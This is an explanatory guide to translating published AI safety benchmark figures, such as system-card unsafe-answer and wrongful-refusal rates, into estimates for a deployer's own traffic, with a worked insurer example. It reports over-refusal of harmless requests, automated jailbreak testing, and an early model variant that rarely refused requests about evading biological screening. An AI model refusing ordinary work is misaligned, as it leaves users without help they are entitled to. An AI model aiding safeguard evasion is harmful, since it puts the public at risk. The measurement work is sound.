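# Estimating how an AI model will behave on your own workload from published safety benchmark figures

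## Why a published safety rate may not hold for your users

Before releasing a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, a developer tests it and publishes some of the results, usually in a system card, a document released with the model. The two rates that matter here are how often the model helped with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The developer chose the prompts, settings and grading method. An organization that builds the model into its own product needs the same two rates for its workload, meaning the requests its users send and the instructions, documents and tools that accompany them. It rarely has these rates at the outset, so it may be tempted to use the developer's.

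There is good reason not to assume that a published safety rate will hold for your users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Many tests fail to measure what they claim to measure, and testers cannot foresee every use. In one study the review cites, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The evaluation gap is a finding about tests in general, so it does not show how far off a given figure will be for a given product, or in which direction.

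### Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals

An unsafe answer gives harmful help that the model should have withheld. A wrongful refusal, which papers call over-refusal, declines a legitimate request. For example, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that an older Llama model, asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), refused on the ground that it could not help harm a living being.

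The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses, and the unsafe answer rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely. A model that refused every request would score 0% on unsafe answers and 100% on wrongful refusals, so neither rate means much alone.

A model can make two kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a model ranks requests by how risky they look and refuses everything past a cut-off. Harmful and harmless requests overlap on that scale, since a nurse and a poisoner may both ask about a lethal dose, so a stricter cut-off refuses more of both. Only a ranking that separates the two groups more cleanly reduces both errors at once.

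Experiments that change a model's prompt or training mostly fit this pattern. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation, at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. Training can have a similar effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared training methods on 500 harmless queries and a standard set of harmful ones. Models trained with R2D, an existing method, refused harmful requests at a high rate but often refused many more harmless ones as well. The paper's own method balanced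 the two better, though it still led to some refusals of harmless queries.

Studies disagree on whether stricter models also refuse more harmless prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark for wrongful refusals, covered 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found the same pattern on freshly generated prompts. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. However, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation (-0.032) across 21 models. One of those models, Airavata-7B, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful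 ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts and models. Deniz and colleagues favored prompts on which models disagree, which tend to lie near the cut-off, where strictness matters most. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas included several small regional models that seem to rank requests poorly. A high refusal rate is not evidence of safety, and a deployer that makes its current model stricter will probably block some legitimate requests.

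An organization may need the estimate to choose between two models, to decide whether a product can launch without an extra filter, or to staff the phone line that refused customers will call. A general figure may be enough to rule out a clearly unsuitable model, but staffing the phone line requires an estimate for the organization's own traffic. How much each failure matters also depends on the product. In an automated research pipeline, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step ends the whole run.

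### Share times rate

Any overall rate is an average over kinds of request. Sort the requests into categories so that each request falls into exactly one. Write *w* for a category's share of the workload and *r* for the failure rate within that category. Then

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any choice of categories. The categories divide up the legitimate requests if the rate is for wrongful refusals, and the harmful requests if it is for unsafe answers. To get the rate of unsafe answers per request of any kind, each share must be a share of all traffic.

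In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) calculate single terms of this sum. They multiply the fraction of a category's test prompts that a model failed to refuse by how common the category is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of prompts about hate, roughly twice its 2.2% rate for self-harm. Hate was also nearly three times as common in real chats, so the estimated exposure was about 7 per 100,000 queries for hate and about 1 for self-harm. Because the failure rates and frequencies come from different collections of prompts, the calculation assumes that the failure rates measured in testing also hold in real conversations, which is often in doubt.

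The companies and numbers in this example are invented. A health insurer wants to put an assistant on its website. The model's vendor tested it on 1,000 legitimate prompts and counted how many it wrongly refused. The insurer expects 100,000 legitimate requests a month.

| Category | Prompts in vendor's test | Wrongful refusals in test | Insurer's monthly requests | Share of insurer's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
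| Administrative | 100 | 0 | 82,000 | 82% |
| Health | 300 | 6 | 17,000 | 17% |
| Personal distress | 600 | 30 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 100,000 | 100% |

The vendor's wrongful refusal rates for the three categories are 0%, 2% and 5%. Weighting them by each category's share of the test gives the published rate, 0.10 × 0% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.60 × 5% = 3.6%. (Real vendors often publish less detail than this.) Weighting a test toward distress is a reasonable way to look for faults, since this model refuses most often there. But an insurer that took the 3.6% at face value would expect 3,600 wrongly refused requests a month.

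The insurer can estimate its own rate by reweighting, which means recomputing the vendor's average with the insurer's shares in place of the test's. That estimate is reliable only if the rates of 0%, 2% and 5% would also hold on the insurer's website.

### Four sources of error

The same bookkeeping shows where a borrowed figure can go wrong. Write *t* for a category's share of the vendor's test and *p* for the rate the vendor measured in it, and keep *w* and *r* for the insurer's share and the insurer's true rate. Adding up over the categories,

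true rate − published rate = sum of (*w* − *t*) × *p* + sum of *w* × (*r* − *p*)

The sum containing *w* − *t* is the error from a difference in mix, meaning the share of requests in each category. The sum containing *r* − *p* is the error from differences in the rate within each category. The rate for the same category can differ between the benchmark and your workload because the model behaves differently on the requests themselves, because the configuration is different, or because the grader or definition is different.

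The mix of questions users ask can have a very large effect on a model's overall rate. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions, depending on the biomedical benchmark. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), it refused in only 3 of the 610 mental-health conversations. A product whose users asked both kinds of question could have a refusal rate almost anywhere between these extremes. The mix matters more the further apart a model's rates are across categories, and would not matter if they were all the same.

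Worse, a test may omit a category entirely, leaving no published rate to weight. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the test prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries. The real queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison shows that the test prompts differ from what typical users write, but not how closely they resemble what attackers write. Kaur also makes the logical point that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on failures in another, unless one assumes some link between the two.

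Behavior can also differ within a category, because your users' requests may be harder or easier than the vendor's. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that average refusal rates rose in every model family when harmless prompts were selected to lie close to the line between what models accept and what they refuse. Rates vary widely even without such selection. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often one model, Llama-3-8B, wrongly refused harmless prompts from four benchmarks. Using the same grader throughout, they got rates of 2.80%, 4.22%, 11.12% and 17.08%. At the insurer, a member's message saying "I can't go on with these bills" and a vendor's test prompt about grief both belong under personal distress, but the model may well treat them differently. Finer categories would turn some of this variation into a difference in the mix of categories, but each category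 would have fewer test results.

Configuration is everything around the model that can change its answers: the system prompt, filters, tools, retrieved documents and reasoning settings. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. In this small sample, the providers ranked in the same order under all four system prompts, so a published comparison between them would have held up better than the rates themselves.

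Finally, the vendor and the deployer may count different things. A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides whether a response is unsafe or a refusal. It is often a language model following written instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on which of 12 versions of those instructions the grader received. Measured rates of wrongful refusal seem to depend less on the grader. The two graders that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed almost perfectly on wrongful refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on unsafe answers (0.356). One grader put the unsafe-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly over responses that helped indirectly or opened with a disclaimer, where the right label is unclear.

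How a benchmark defines safety can mislead you as much as how it grades responses. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard whose "safety" score averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful prompts with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. The rank correlation between this combined score and their own ranking of models on fresh harmful prompts was -0.016, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the seven refusal tests alone, the correlation was 0.670.

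Kaur describes a harm rate as a joint property of the model, the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and the way they sampled. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that organizations differ in their protocols, graders, reporting conventions and the number of attempts they allow an attacker. Two vendors' figures can therefore differ even when their models behave alike.

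## Reading what the vendor measured

Before relying on a published rate, an organization should find out how the vendor produced it. These are the questions to ask:

- How did the vendor choose the prompts? They may come from ordinary traffic, from experts or from attacks that defeated an earlier model.
- What is the rate a share of? The denominator may be harmful prompts, legitimate prompts or all requests. The unit may be a prompt, a turn, a whole conversation or a session with several attempts.
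- Which configuration did the vendor test, and which version of the model?
- Who or what graded the responses, and what counted as a failure?
- Which languages did the prompts cover?
- How wide is the interval around the rate, and what does it measure?
- Does the vendor give a rate for each category, or only an average?

The unit of a published rate matters because a refusal rate per request is not enough to work out how many conversations will include a refusal. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 3.6% of requests, and every conversation contains five requests. The share of conversations affected could be anywhere from 3.6%, if every request in those conversations is refused, to 18%, if no conversation has more than one refusal. An organization that staffs a phone line for refused customers needs to know where in that range it falls.

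The same problem is worse in tests with repeated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. If a model had a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt, independently of the others, it would have a 37% chance of passing a test with a hundred attempts.

### GPT-6 Astra: prompts that earlier models failed

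OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its main safety test uses conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, because recent models had come close to the top score on an older, easier set. The score, called the safe completion rate, is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stayed within OpenAI's own safety policies.

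OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average production traffic, and gives the same warning for its tests with users under 18. A model that failed 10% of these conversations would probably fail a much smaller percentage of all conversations. To estimate that percentage, you would need to know what share of traffic is this hard and how often the model fails on the rest.

Choosing prompts this way also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 1 in 100 harmful requests unsafely, but mostly different ones. If a tester collects the old model's failures and the new model repeats only a tenth of them, the new model will score 90% on that set and the old one close to zero, though neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training. It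 expected two older models to score lower because attacker programs had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. That helps to show that Astra had not just learned to recognize particular attacks, but the older models were still at a disadvantage.

On this card, Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. Selecting prompts partly because the predecessor failed on them favors that result. A decline would be more informative, because the selection could not explain it.

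The figures in the card come from different configurations. OpenAI ran the main test without system-level safeguards, the protections that surround the model in its products, to check the model's underlying behavior. It ran the under-18 tests with the protections for that age group switched on.

The numbers can also change after publication. On September 22, 19 days after the card came out, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a health benchmark to correct a misconfigured test. OpenAI also cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. Anyone who copies a figure into a procurement document should record the date with it.

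### Fable 5.1: two results for one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, is more useful to a deployer in that it reports most safety rates for two configurations. The first is the model without a system prompt, accessed through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call it. The second is the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt.

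| Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful prompts, all areas | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Wrongful refusals of benign prompts, all areas | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Harmless responses to risky prompts, disordered eating | 95.69% (±0.96) | 99.43% (±0.36) |
| Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately, suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
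| Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately, child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately, elections | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

The first two rows come from single prompts in 16 policy areas. A response counts as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so the unsafe answer rate through the API is 5.33%. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this kind discouraged drug use but were still flagged for their procedural detail. An addiction service might want its assistant to give these answers, in which case it would not consider part of the 5.33% to be failures.

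The 0% wrongful refusal rate applies to one set of benign prompts. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts taking opposing positions, the same model refused 2.1% of prompts, again through the API without a system prompt. The definition of a wrongful refusal is also narrow, covering only cases in which the model declined to engage. An answer that engaged but surrounded the useful part with excessive warnings would presumably not count, though a customer might find it just as unhelpful.

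The prompts were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and the headline rates combine all seven languages. The test did not include Spanish, which would matter if the health insurer had Spanish-speaking members. Even if all its members wrote in English, the insurer could not assume that the combined rates matched the rates for English.

The overall rate also combines policy areas with very different results. Through the API, the unsafe answer rate was 0.10% for child safety, 0.70% for suicide and self-harm and 4.31% for disordered eating. All three are below the overall 5.33%, so the remaining areas must average above it. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, its previous release, to one area, illegal substances.

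The multi-turn rows need the most care. For each case, Anthropic's policy experts specified a persona, its objectives and its tactics, and another Claude model played the user. The rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so one poor reply fails the whole conversation. The test uses whole conversations that experts designed to be difficult, while the insurer's 1,000 monthly requests about personal distress are single requests from ordinary members. If its vendor published the same 60% for self-harm, the insurer should therefore not expect the model to mishandle 400 of those requests. A lower score for self-harm than for child safety also doesn't show that the model handles self-harm worse, because each area has its own grading rubric and Anthropic advises against comparing across them.

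The gap between single prompts and conversations still matters. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time through the API. Given the 60% result for conversations, that figure would offer little reassurance to a deployer whose users talk with the model at length.

### What the vendor's system prompt changes

With the claude.ai prompt in place, the unsafe answer rate on single prompts fell roughly elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. Wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other, but here the increase was much smaller than the reduction.

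A firm that buys API access and writes its own prompt is using neither configuration. If its prompt doesn't mention safety, the API column is the closer guide, but the model could behave worse than that column shows. An instruction to stay in character, or never to turn a customer away, could make the model more likely to give harmful help than it is with no instructions. A prompt that confines the model to insurance questions could have the opposite effect and produce refusals that appear in neither column.

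The claude.ai column shows how well a prompt can work when its writers have seen the test results. Before launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Anthropic then added language to the claude.ai prompt to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective. The prompt already told the model not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. Vendors should fix the faults they find, but a prompt revised in response to test conversations may do somewhat better on those conversations than on new ones.

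The benefit also varies by subject. On self-harm conversations, all four models for which Anthropic gives both results scored 21 to 42 percentage points higher on claude.ai. On election conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the intervals. An API customer therefore cannot adjust published rates for the missing prompt by a standard amount.

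Even the safety ranking of two Claude models can change between the API and claude.ai. Through the API, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful single prompts and Fable 5.1 to 94.67%. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 led with 99.53% against 98.54%. The intervals do not overlap in either setting, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal. Rankings therefore do not always stay the same when the system prompt changes, although they did in the small biology study by Weidener and colleagues.

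The same applies to models other than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai prompt, and said it was working on a fix in training for later models. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests. An API customer who omits such instructions lacks a protection that claude.ai has.

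Anthropic encourages developers on the API to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. The claude.ai prompt is public, so the insurer could borrow its passages on self-harm. The rest of the insurer's prompt would still differ, so only a test with the complete prompt would show whether the borrowed text reproduces the 94% result. That test should include legitimate requests, since the added instructions may cause the model to refuse them.

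Both columns also leave out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as real-time monitoring of the model's activity. These can reduce unsafe answers but also add refusals. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity go to a weaker model, and that API customers must set up this fallback themselves.

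### What the interval leaves out

The ± figures on the Fable 5.1 card look like 95% intervals for sampling error. One failure in the election test's 300 harmful prompts gives a pass rate of 99.67%, and the usual 95% interval for that count is about ±0.66 points, which matches the margin Anthropic prints.

Such an interval estimates how much the rate would move if the vendor reran the test with new prompts from the same source, keeping the configuration and grader the same. Adding the claude.ai system prompt moved the rate of harmless responses by 4.86 percentage points, more than six times the reported margin of 0.73. A deployer who wrote "94.67%, give or take 0.73" in a risk assessment would claim far more precision than the figure has outside the vendor's test.

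Sampling error can be larger than a simple calculation suggests, because conversations that grow out of the same scenario are not fully independent. About 50 independent conversations would produce the printed margins for self-harm, ±14 at 60% and ±7 at 94%. Anthropic's new test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) generates ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios. Fable 5.1 handled 65% of them appropriately, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card. If all 160 conversations were independent, the margin would be about 7 points. If the ten from each scenario always turned out alike, there would in effect be only sixteen results, and the margin would be about 23 points. The actual margin is presumably between these two figures, and a reader needs the number of scenarios as well as the number of conversations to estimate it.

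Some figures are reported without a margin of error, including the 0% for wrongful refusals and the 100% for child safety. The usual method calculates the margin from variation in the results, and a test with zero failures has no variation. The true failure rate may still be above zero.

### How long a figure lasts

Both cards describe models that already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. An organization that plans to use a newer model should start from that model's card.

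Safety figures can change substantially even when the version number hardly does, so an old figure may not apply to a new release. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the harmless rate on single harmful prompts through the API fell from 96.94% to 94.67%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that, between the same versions, appropriate handling of multi-turn conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% to 73% through the API. For conversations about tracking and surveillance, it fell from 96% to 73%. On claude.ai, the biological weapons figure fell only from 92% to 89%, so the change affected API customers much more than app users.

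A model can also change while keeping the same name. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several variants of the model. An early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when OpenAI's system-level biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with production safeguards also refused every request. The refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" on this task was therefore either close to zero or 100%, depending on the variant and its safeguards.

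### An outside index

Third-party testing removes one difficulty, since one organization applies the same tests to many vendors' models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such a comparison on December 1. Its Safety Index combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones, including OR-Bench, the benchmark for wrongful refusals. The fifth is the company's own test of whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

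The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, so a model cannot come first by refusing everything. Refusals get more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This first version covers content harms, including self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and also covers offensive hacking.

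That weighting suits a general warning about misuse better than it suits a deployer with mostly legitimate traffic. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 85% of harmless ones would score 94.3, and so would a model that refused 93% and answered 97%. But the first model refuses five times as many harmless requests as the second, and the second answers seven times as many harmful ones as the first, so the insurer would want to see the two rates separately.

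The index omits some areas that may matter more to such a firm than those it covers. Artificial Analysis leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias, manipulation and ideological preference, and areas that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy. It plans to add these later. For a health insurer, one of the most obvious risks is disclosing one member's records to another. Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who is asking, and a high rank on the index doesn't show that a model can make that distinction.

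The index also tests models in somewhat different configurations. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, where the developers' filters may be active, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This fits its stated aim of simulating what a motivated attacker could do with each model. If a firm planned to run an open-weight model behind a good filter, the model's ranking would be lower than the finished product deserved.

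### Which conclusions each figure supports

A deployer may want to know what failure rate to expect on its own workload, how several models rank, or whether a new version is better than the last. Few figures are useful for all three.

| Type of figure | Level on your workload | Ranking of models | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on prompts that earlier models failed (GPT-6 Astra) | None | Weak, because the set disadvantages the models whose failures supplied it | A decline is informative, an improvement much less so |
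| Single-prompt rate without a system prompt (Fable 5.1, API) | A first guess for each category, if your requests and configuration are similar | Within one card, for use with little or no system prompt | Yes, within one card |
| Single-prompt rate with the vendor's system prompt (Fable 5.1, claude.ai) | None for an API customer with a different prompt | For the vendor's own app | For the app, though prompt and model may both have changed |
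| Multi-turn rate with simulated users | None | Within one risk area, if the difference is clearly larger than sampling error | Large changes within one risk area |
| Outside composite (Artificial Analysis) | None | A shortlist, for the harms it covers | Only while the tests and weights stay the same |
| Figures from different cards, set side by side | None | None | None, unless the vendor confirms that the test did not change |
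| Rate with no account of prompts, configuration or grading | None | None | None |

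## Describing your own workload in categories

The insurer in the example already knows that 82% of its requests are administrative, 17% are about health and 1% are about personal distress. A real insurer would have to estimate those shares by sampling its requests and sorting them into categories that match the vendor's. Errors in these shares carry through to the final estimate, and the share of a small category such as distress is the easiest to get wrong.

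### Drawing the sample

The sample should use the same unit as the published rate. Most single-prompt rates are per request, so the insurer should sample requests at random, not conversations. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about distress and has eight requests, while the others have four each. Distress then makes up 0.5% of conversations but about 1% of requests. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the company's Signals statistics on ChatGPT use come from a uniform sample of messages, whereas an earlier paper used one randomly chosen message from each sampled conversation. Some of the reported shares differ as a result.

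Each sampled request should include the messages before it, since a question like "what about the other one?" could refer to a dental plan or a second bottle of pills. OpenAI gives its classifiers up to ten earlier messages.

The sample also has to cover weekends and seasonal peaks, because people ask for different things then. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An insurer that sampled only office hours during its enrollment season would probably overestimate its share of administrative requests and underestimate its share of requests from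 people in distress. Anthropic used to take seven-day samples and now samples continuously. An organization that draws the same number of requests every day should weight each day by its actual traffic, or quiet days will count for too much.

A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about 20 that involve distress, which would put the share between 0.6% and 1.5%. Sampling whole conversations gives less precision, because requests in the same conversation tend to be alike. Kaur gives the standard correction for clustered prompts, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the average number of requests per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten requests per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 requests give about as much precision as 1,050 independent ones.

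It helps to oversample rare categories and then correct for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest gives items a higher chance of selection if its existing safety models rate them as risky. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In three policy areas, the oversampling multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by between 6 and 11. The insurer could do the same for requests containing words that suggest distress. It could also use the method to find harmful requests, which will probably be rarer still. Every request must keep some chance of selection, and the oversampling should be moderate, because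 the most extreme setting in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate one.

Exclusions can also distort the mix. OpenAI leaves out users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These rules are sensible for a published study, but an insurer's members may be more likely to delete a conversation about despair than one about a claim form. If they deleted half of their distress requests and 5% of the rest, a true share of 1% would look like about 0.5%. Leaving out banned accounts could distort an estimate of unsafe answers even more, since those accounts may have sent many of the harmful requests. An organization that has to exclude records should at least count them by reason, so it can estimate how much the exclusions might shift each share.

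### Personal data

A health insurer's logs contain names, diagnoses and bank details. OpenAI removes personal information from messages with a language model, separates the messages from users' accounts, and has another model classify them so that no researcher reads them. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot using scrubbed conversations with anonymized user IDs, and reported only aggregates over more than 200 users.

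Nobody can check the labels against the real traffic without permission to read the messages. OpenAI tested its classifiers against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat does not represent typical use, so a classifier's accuracy there may not hold elsewhere. An insurer would do better to let a few authorized staff read a scrubbed sample on a secure system and delete it after a fixed period. The scrubbing should replace each removed detail with a placeholder such as "[medication]", because otherwise a reader may not be able to tell what the request was about.

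### Choosing the categories

A category is useful if the vendor reports a rate for it and the model treats the requests in it alike. Schemes from usage research often meet neither condition. OpenAI's Signals data use seven broad topics, such as Writing, Technical Help and Practical Guidance, while the Fable 5.1 card reports safety results by policy area. Practical Guidance includes health questions, creative brainstorming and household repair advice. Even the finer labels combine very different requests. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier list "Im feeling worried" and a question about plans for a tenth wedding anniversary as examples of the same label. It is safer to start from the vendor's list of areas, add a category for ordinary business, and split further only where the model's rates are likely to differ.

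Categories that are too broad average together very different rates. Suppose the insurer merged health and distress into one "sensitive" category. The vendor's model wrongly refused 36 of the 900 sensitive test prompts, or 4%, which would mean 720 wrongful refusals among the insurer's 18,000 sensitive requests a month. Separate categories give an estimate of 390, from 2% of 17,000 health requests and 5% of 1,000 distress requests. The merged estimate is nearly twice as high because two-thirds of the vendor's sensitive prompts were about distress, compared with one in 18 of the insurer's requests.

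If categories are too narrow, each contains too few results. If the insurer split administrative requests into 20 kinds, the vendor's 100 prompts would provide about five for each kind, and zero refusals in five prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 45%. The insurer's own sample would also be too small. If 20 distress requests were divided among ten equally common subcategories, each would have two on average, and at least one would probably have none. That subcategory would get a weight of zero even though members do send such requests.

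People also need to apply the categories consistently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared a classifier's labels with labels assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes, but only 0.55 on what the user was trying to do. Only 35% of the conversations that the classifier marked as "expressing", meaning that the user wanted neither information nor a task done, belonged in that category, and distress may be just as hard to label.

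Even a good category scheme cannot guarantee that the vendor's harmful prompts resemble the ones a deployer receives. Kaur compared two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with real chats and found much the same result for shared wording as for meaning, with similarity of about 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the chats. Those chats were ordinary traffic, so it remains unknown how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could answer this. A deployer should keep the harmful requests it finds in its own logs, since they may be the best evidence it can get.

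### Labeling requests with a model

Few organizations can read 100,000 requests by hand, so most will have a language model sort them. The model's mistakes matter most for small categories. Suppose the insurer's classifier catches 90% of the real distress requests and wrongly labels 1% of other requests as distress.

| | Labeled distress | Labeled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really distress | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
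| Really something else | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The classifier is right about 99% of the time, yet its labels give a distress share of 1.89%, nearly double the true 1%. More than half of the requests it labels as distress are mislabeled. Requests without distress are 99 times as common as those with it, so even a low error rate produces about as many false labels as there are real cases. Small shares are common in real traffic. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

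Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other requests that it wrongly labels. The insurer's estimated share is (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%. This estimate is very sensitive to *f*. An *f* of 0.5% would give about 1.6%, and an *f* of 1.5% would give about 0.4%.

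A hand-checked subsample can correct the share without a separate estimate of *f*. Say the insurer's staff read 400 of the 1,890 requests labeled as distress and find that 190 of them, or 47.5%, really are. They also read 2,000 of the other 98,110 and find two that the classifier missed, or 0.1%. The corrected number of distress requests is

1,890 × 47.5% + 98,110 × 0.1% ≈ 898 + 98 = 996

which is very close to the true 1,000. The 898 is accurate to within about 90 requests. The 98 is much less certain, because finding two cases in 2,000 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 350 missed requests a month. Reading thousands of claims questions to find two cries for help is tedious, but without it the insurer would not know how much distress its classifier overlooks.

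Staff should check a random sample of requests from each label. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items using the same sampling design as the main estimate, because a convenience sample can misstate the error rates. Correcting several categories at once requires a table of how often the classifier gives each label to requests from each true category. The table has nine entries for three categories and 100 for ten, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that stable estimates require enough hand-labeled examples in every category. The same methods can correct for errors in grading responses.

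Asking the classifier the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for checking by hand, because a model that misreads a message once will usually misread it again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

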